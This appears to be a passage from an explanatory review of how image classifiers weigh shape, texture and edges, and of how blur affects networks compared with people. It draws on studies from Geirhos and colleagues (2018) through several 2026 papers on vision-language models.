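In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers thought in the 2010s and much as the shape rule assumes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different objects. A ResNet-50 labelled a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant "Indian elephant", with a confidence of 0.64.

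The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, using only originals that all four of their networks had labelled correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons.

| Who answered | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

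These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

Two simpler tests supported the same conclusion. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings of the objects' edges. However, they had never trained on silhouettes or drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. A network that could process only 9 by 9 pixels at a time, too small an area to show an object's outline, gives better evidence that outlines are often unnecessary. Its top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

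The preference for texture also depended on training. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the repainted pictures did not isolate texture. The "texture" included colours and pieces of outline, and style transfer spread it over the background as well as the object. Both would make networks more likely to choose the texture label. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape label.

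They also argue that preferring a cue in a conflict is different from depending on it. A network may classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, and still fail when something breaks up the contours. Dependence matters more for predicting the output on a blurred or covered photograph, because blur and obstructions remove cues and rarely swap one object's surface for another's.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, most of them ones that a ResNet50 had labelled very confidently. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The pictures came in four altered versions:

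1. To break the global shape, the researchers cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
2. To break the local shape as well, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide.
3. To weaken texture, they averaged each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, which smooths fur but leaves boundaries fairly sharp.
4. To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

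The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| Who named the object | Global shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
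| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Breaking the local shape hurt the performance of the ResNet50 with basic training by far the most. Weakening texture hurt it slightly more than breaking the outline did. Burgert and colleagues may be right that such networks do not depend mainly on texture, but this one depended even less on the outline.

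The size of the gap is less certain, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical texture filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have done more damage. Some of the loss from shuffling also came from the borders between pieces. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet50 was right on 54% of pictures when the researchers only drew the grid lines over the intact photograph, and on 7% when they shuffled the pieces, so the lines alone accounted for about half of the damage.

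Modern training made the same ResNet50 much less dependent on local shape. One reason may be CutMix, a training technique that pastes a piece of one photograph into another, so the network trains on chopped-up pictures. Going by the training recipes that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the four networks trained without CutMix kept 22% to 42% of their accuracy when local shape was broken, and the eight trained with it kept 44% to 76%. The researchers warn that such techniques may have affected their results. Modern networks may therefore have improved more on shuffled pieces than on other damage to local shape, such as blur.

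How much a classifier depends on shape also varies by label. Across all thousand ImageNet labels, a ResNet50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy when local shape was broken and 62% when texture was weakened. It depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the labels. It depended unusually little on local shape for some labels, including "zebra", "spider's web", "stone wall" and "guacamole". A person would also recognise most of these by their surface.

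The pattern changed again when Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on medical, satellite and aerial pictures. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy in most of the five medical collections, but not in a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Weakening texture substantially reduced accuracy in all five collections of satellite and aerial pictures, probably because farmland and housing look like patterns from above. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the damage from losing texture or colour in these pictures, in some cases by up to 20%. A rule that helps people predict a classifier of street scenes may therefore not work for a classifier of fields.

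### Outline or edges

The shape rule does badly on older convolutional networks, whether the outline is kept or lost. These networks often fail to recognise silhouettes, which keep the whole outline. The basic ResNet50 also kept 83% of its accuracy on photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces, which no longer have the object's outline. Such a network would probably fail to recognise a train that fog had reduced to a grey box, but it might still recognise one if a bridge hid everything except a few carriage windows and a door.

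The edge rule fits better because breaking up short contours did the most damage. But sharp edges are not enough to preserve the output, although participants in the blurring task expected them to be. Line drawings consist only of sharp edges, yet the networks did worse on them than on silhouettes. The 6 by 6 shuffle keeps every edge inside a piece sharp, yet the basic ResNet50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Contours apparently have to be long enough to form a recognisable part, such as a wheel or a headlight.

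A more cautious version of the edge rule is that an output is at risk of changing when the contours within an object's parts soften or break. Participants seem to have got the edge rule from SmoothGrad maps, which may therefore have pointed them to a cue that their ResNet18, an older convolutional design, actually used. If so, knowing the cue didn't help them much, because they still had to judge how much softening would change the output.

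### What blur removes

For Gaussian blur, the most common kind, it is easy to calculate how much detail disappears. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some fine and some coarse. The frequency *f* of a pattern is the number of stripe pairs per pixel, so if one light and one dark stripe together take up ten pixels, *f* is 0.1. Gaussian blur weights neighbouring pixels by a bell curve whose width is σ pixels. It multiplies the contrast of each pattern by

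exp(−2π²σ²*f*²)

When σ is 2 and *f* is 0.1, the exponent is about −0.79, which leaves 45% of the contrast. When *f* is 0.25, the exponent is about −4.9, which leaves less than 1%.

| Width of one light and one dark stripe | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels (*f* = 0.25) | 29% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 pixels (*f* = 0.1) | 82% | 45% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 40 pixels (*f* = 0.025) | 99% | 95% | 73% | 29% |
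| 100 pixels (*f* = 0.01) | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose a train fills most of a picture 224 pixels wide, the size many networks take, and its window frames repeat every ten pixels. A blur of σ = 5 nearly erases the window frames but barely changes the contrast between the dark train and the bright sky, because that contrast is mostly coarse. The train's outline remains, but its border becomes a ramp about 13 pixels wide. A person still sees a blurry train, while a network that depends on the contours of windows and wheels has lost most of its evidence.

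Blur usually removes texture before shape. Burgert and colleagues measured each on its own scale and found that Gaussian blur at σ = 2 left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape, where shape meant mainly edges. Mild blur can therefore change labels that depend on texture. Stronger blur can change those that depend on local shape, but only very heavy blur erases the outline.

The same σ can have little effect or a severe one, depending on the size of the picture. The formula depends on σ multiplied by *f*, so doubling both the picture's size and σ leaves the effect on the object unchanged. Software often shrinks a photograph before the network receives it. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a blur of σ = 9 to about σ = 1. Someone looking at the full-size photograph may therefore see obvious blur that hardly affects the network's input.

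A network can apparently recognise shapes and still depend on sharp contours to do so. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs relied more on shape than the ordinary network did, but it was less robust to blur. It was more robust to nearly every other distortion they tried, including noise and low contrast. They suggest that the repainted images contained too much fine detail, which the network learned to rely on.

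### People and older networks under blur

In one of the first careful comparisons, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people recruited online to name ten breeds of dog in photographs with Gaussian blur from σ = 2 to σ = 10. They excluded one person who had scored only 8% on clear pictures. People could take their time and look at examples of each breed while they answered. They were right 92.9% of the time on clear pictures, about as often as the three networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50), and did much better than the networks on blurred pictures. Training the networks further on blurred pictures helped, but the networks remained well behind people.

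The procedure may have widened the gap a little. Each photograph appeared first with the heaviest blur and returned with less blur only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the lighter levels. Someone who guessed at random among ten breeds each time would average 10% at the heaviest of the five levels but 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) at the lightest, after up to five guesses. Dodge and Karam tested the networks in the same way, but a network that returns the same wrong breed at every level gains nothing from the extra guesses.

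People and networks also made different mistakes. Dodge and Karam recorded how often each breed was mistaken for each other breed, and people's confusions correlated only weakly with the networks'. Under heavy distortion, the networks without extra training put most photographs into one or two breeds.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used broader categories, such as "dog" and "car", and showed each photograph for only 200 milliseconds. Six students named objects at eight levels of blur, up to σ = 40 in pictures 224 pixels wide. The students did clearly better than GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, despite having little time to work out each picture. As pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 categories about equally, while the networks increasingly chose only a few. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 labelled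 almost every picture a bottle.

The researchers then trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on blurred pictures beat people at recognising them, and the same was true for every other distortion with human data. But this training rarely helped with distortions the networks hadn't been trained on. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture that didn't include a particular kind of noise were right only 11% to 14% of the time on that noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

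So a classifier's response to blur depends on its training pictures as well as its design. If those pictures were blurred, the classifier may recognise things that its users can't. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures that imitate how human sight develops. As blur increased, an ordinary ResNet-50 quickly lost accuracy, while one of these networks roughly followed human performance.

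### Errors at the same level of difficulty

A person and a network with the same average accuracy can fail on different pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people and 31 models under 14 kinds of distortion, including blur. The models were 13 convolutional networks, nine grouped as vision transformers (though one of these, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network) and nine vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP, a 2021 design that matches pictures with text.

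A blur of σ = 5 and a contrast of 5% are not on the same scale, so Xu and colleagues measured each distortion by how much harder it made the task for people. They converted each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and calculated

difficulty score = (average logit when distorted − average logit when clear) / standard deviation when clear

For clear pictures, the average logit of people's accuracy was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers accuracy to 70%, the logit is 0.85, which is 4.6 standard deviations below that average, so the score is −4.6. A statistical method then sorted the distortions into four groups: about as easy as clear pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and hopeless. Blur at σ = 1 did not significantly change people's accuracy, but at σ = 40 they did no better than chance.

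To compare errors, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa on whether each answer was right or wrong, so a κ of 1 here means a person and a model get exactly the same pictures wrong.

Across all distortions, the vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks failed more like people than transformers did, but the order reversed on very hard pictures. With blur, however, transformers matched people's errors better than convolutional networks did even at moderate levels. Under severe blur, κ was close to zero for the convolutional networks and exceptionally high for the vision-language models. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

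A κ near zero is a serious problem for belief projection. It means that when blur is severe, whether a person recognises a particular photograph is almost no help in predicting whether an older convolutional network will.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models chose the same wrong label for pictures that both got wrong. Under severe blur, people agreed with each other on wrong labels much more than models agreed with people, and this gap was larger than for low contrast or the removal of coarse detail. For example, a blurred bear may look like a dog to most people and like something else to a network. Zhou and Firestone's experiments suggested that people can often guess a classifier's wrong label when given two options. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that under heavy blur, people can't do this simply by reporting what the picture looks like to them.

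Part of the mismatch may come from detail that people never see. In Geirhos and colleagues' blur experiment, 256 pixels on the screen spanned three degrees of the viewer's visual field, so the screen could show up to about 43 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree. Normal (20/20) eyesight can resolve only about 30, but a network receives all of that detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) slightly blurred the pictures given to ordinary classifiers, without retraining the classifiers, and most then made errors more like people's. The researchers suggest that the blur imitates what the human eye passes on during a brief glimpse. If so, some of a network's surprising answers on sharp pictures may depend on patterns too fine for its user to notice.

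### Vision-language models in 2026

The large gap between people and machines under blur has closed for the strongest current models, at least with common objects. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave 14 vision-language models 160 grey photographs at each of eight blur levels and compared them with four people who had seen such photographs for 200 milliseconds. Blur lowered the accuracy of every model, and none tolerated more blur than people did. Seven models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, lost between 0.80 and 1.25 times as much accuracy as people, which Chen counted as an equal loss. At one intermediate level, people named 59% of the objects and Gemini 61%.

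The overlap in errors was also nearly human. Between a model and people, κ was at most 0.35. Between two people, it was 0.40.

These comparisons depend on very few people. Xu and colleagues' data also came from four people for each condition, and both studies used the same public benchmark, so they don't provide independent evidence about human vision. The short viewing time matters even more, because somebody checking a classifier can study a blurred photograph for as long as they like and will probably recognise objects they would have missed in a fifth of a second. Users will therefore still tend to overestimate a model that only matches people who had a glimpse.

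Mild blur seems to do little harm even to small models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test that applied blur of σ = 2 to 100 pictures that the models had answered correctly when clear. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lost no accuracy, and a three-billion-parameter one lost four percentage points. Pictures chosen this way may have been unusually easy.

Blur matters more when a label depends on fine detail. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) studied photographs of household products taken by blind people and people with low vision. Many of the photographs were blurred, rotated or badly framed. Sighted people could identify some products that vision-language models had difficulty with, such as a can of chicken corn chowder and a tube of skin cream. A blurred can is still easy to recognise as a can, but identifying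 its flavour may depend on a few printed words. A person can also use the colours and layout of a familiar package.

Chen also reversed the prediction problem by asking the three proprietary models to estimate how accurately people would name objects at each level of blur. The models predicted between 80% and 98% of the true loss in accuracy, but only between 42% and 74% when they made a separate estimate for each photograph. Like people predicting a classifier, they estimated roughly how much harm blur does overall, but were less accurate about its effect on a particular photograph.

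### When a person's own recognition is a guide

Many people would reason that if they can still recognise the object, so can the model. With the measurements above, it is possible to estimate how often this is true. Let *h* be the share of pictures that the person recognises, *m* the share that the model recognises, and κ the overlap in their errors. The agreement expected by chance is

*e* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

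From the definition of κ, the chance that the model recognises a picture that the person has recognised is

*m* + κ(1 − *e*) / (2*h*)

The table's second row combines Chen's figures for people and Gemini with the highest κ found for any model, on the assumption that this κ applies at that level of blur. The other rows are invented to match the situations described.

| Situation | Person recognises | Model recognises | κ | If the person recognises it, the model does too |
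|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no blur | 97% | 97% | 0.35 | 98% |
| Strong blur, current vision-language model, brief glimpse | 59% | 61% | 0.35 | 75% |
| The same model, but the person can take their time | 90% | 61% | 0.20 | 66% |
| Strong blur, older convolutional network | 60% | 30% | 0 | 30% |

With almost no blur, the rule works, but mainly because the model recognises nearly everything. In the second row, if the person recognises an object, the chance that the model does too rises from 61% to 75%, so the model would still miss one in four of the objects the person recognised. The rule becomes less reliable when the person has more time, because they then recognise many pictures that the model does not.

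In the last row, the person's recognition adds no information, and the rule is wrong more often than right. High expectations do the most harm in this situation. Mueller and colleagues found with their 17 transforms that people tend to expect machines to fail where they would fail themselves.

All of these measurements come from pictures that were blurred all over. In the blurring task, the blurred rectangle left 64% of each picture sharp, so the ResNet18 could still use any wheels, windows or tracks outside it. People who applied the edge rule there had to consider which contours the blur covered and how much it softened them.
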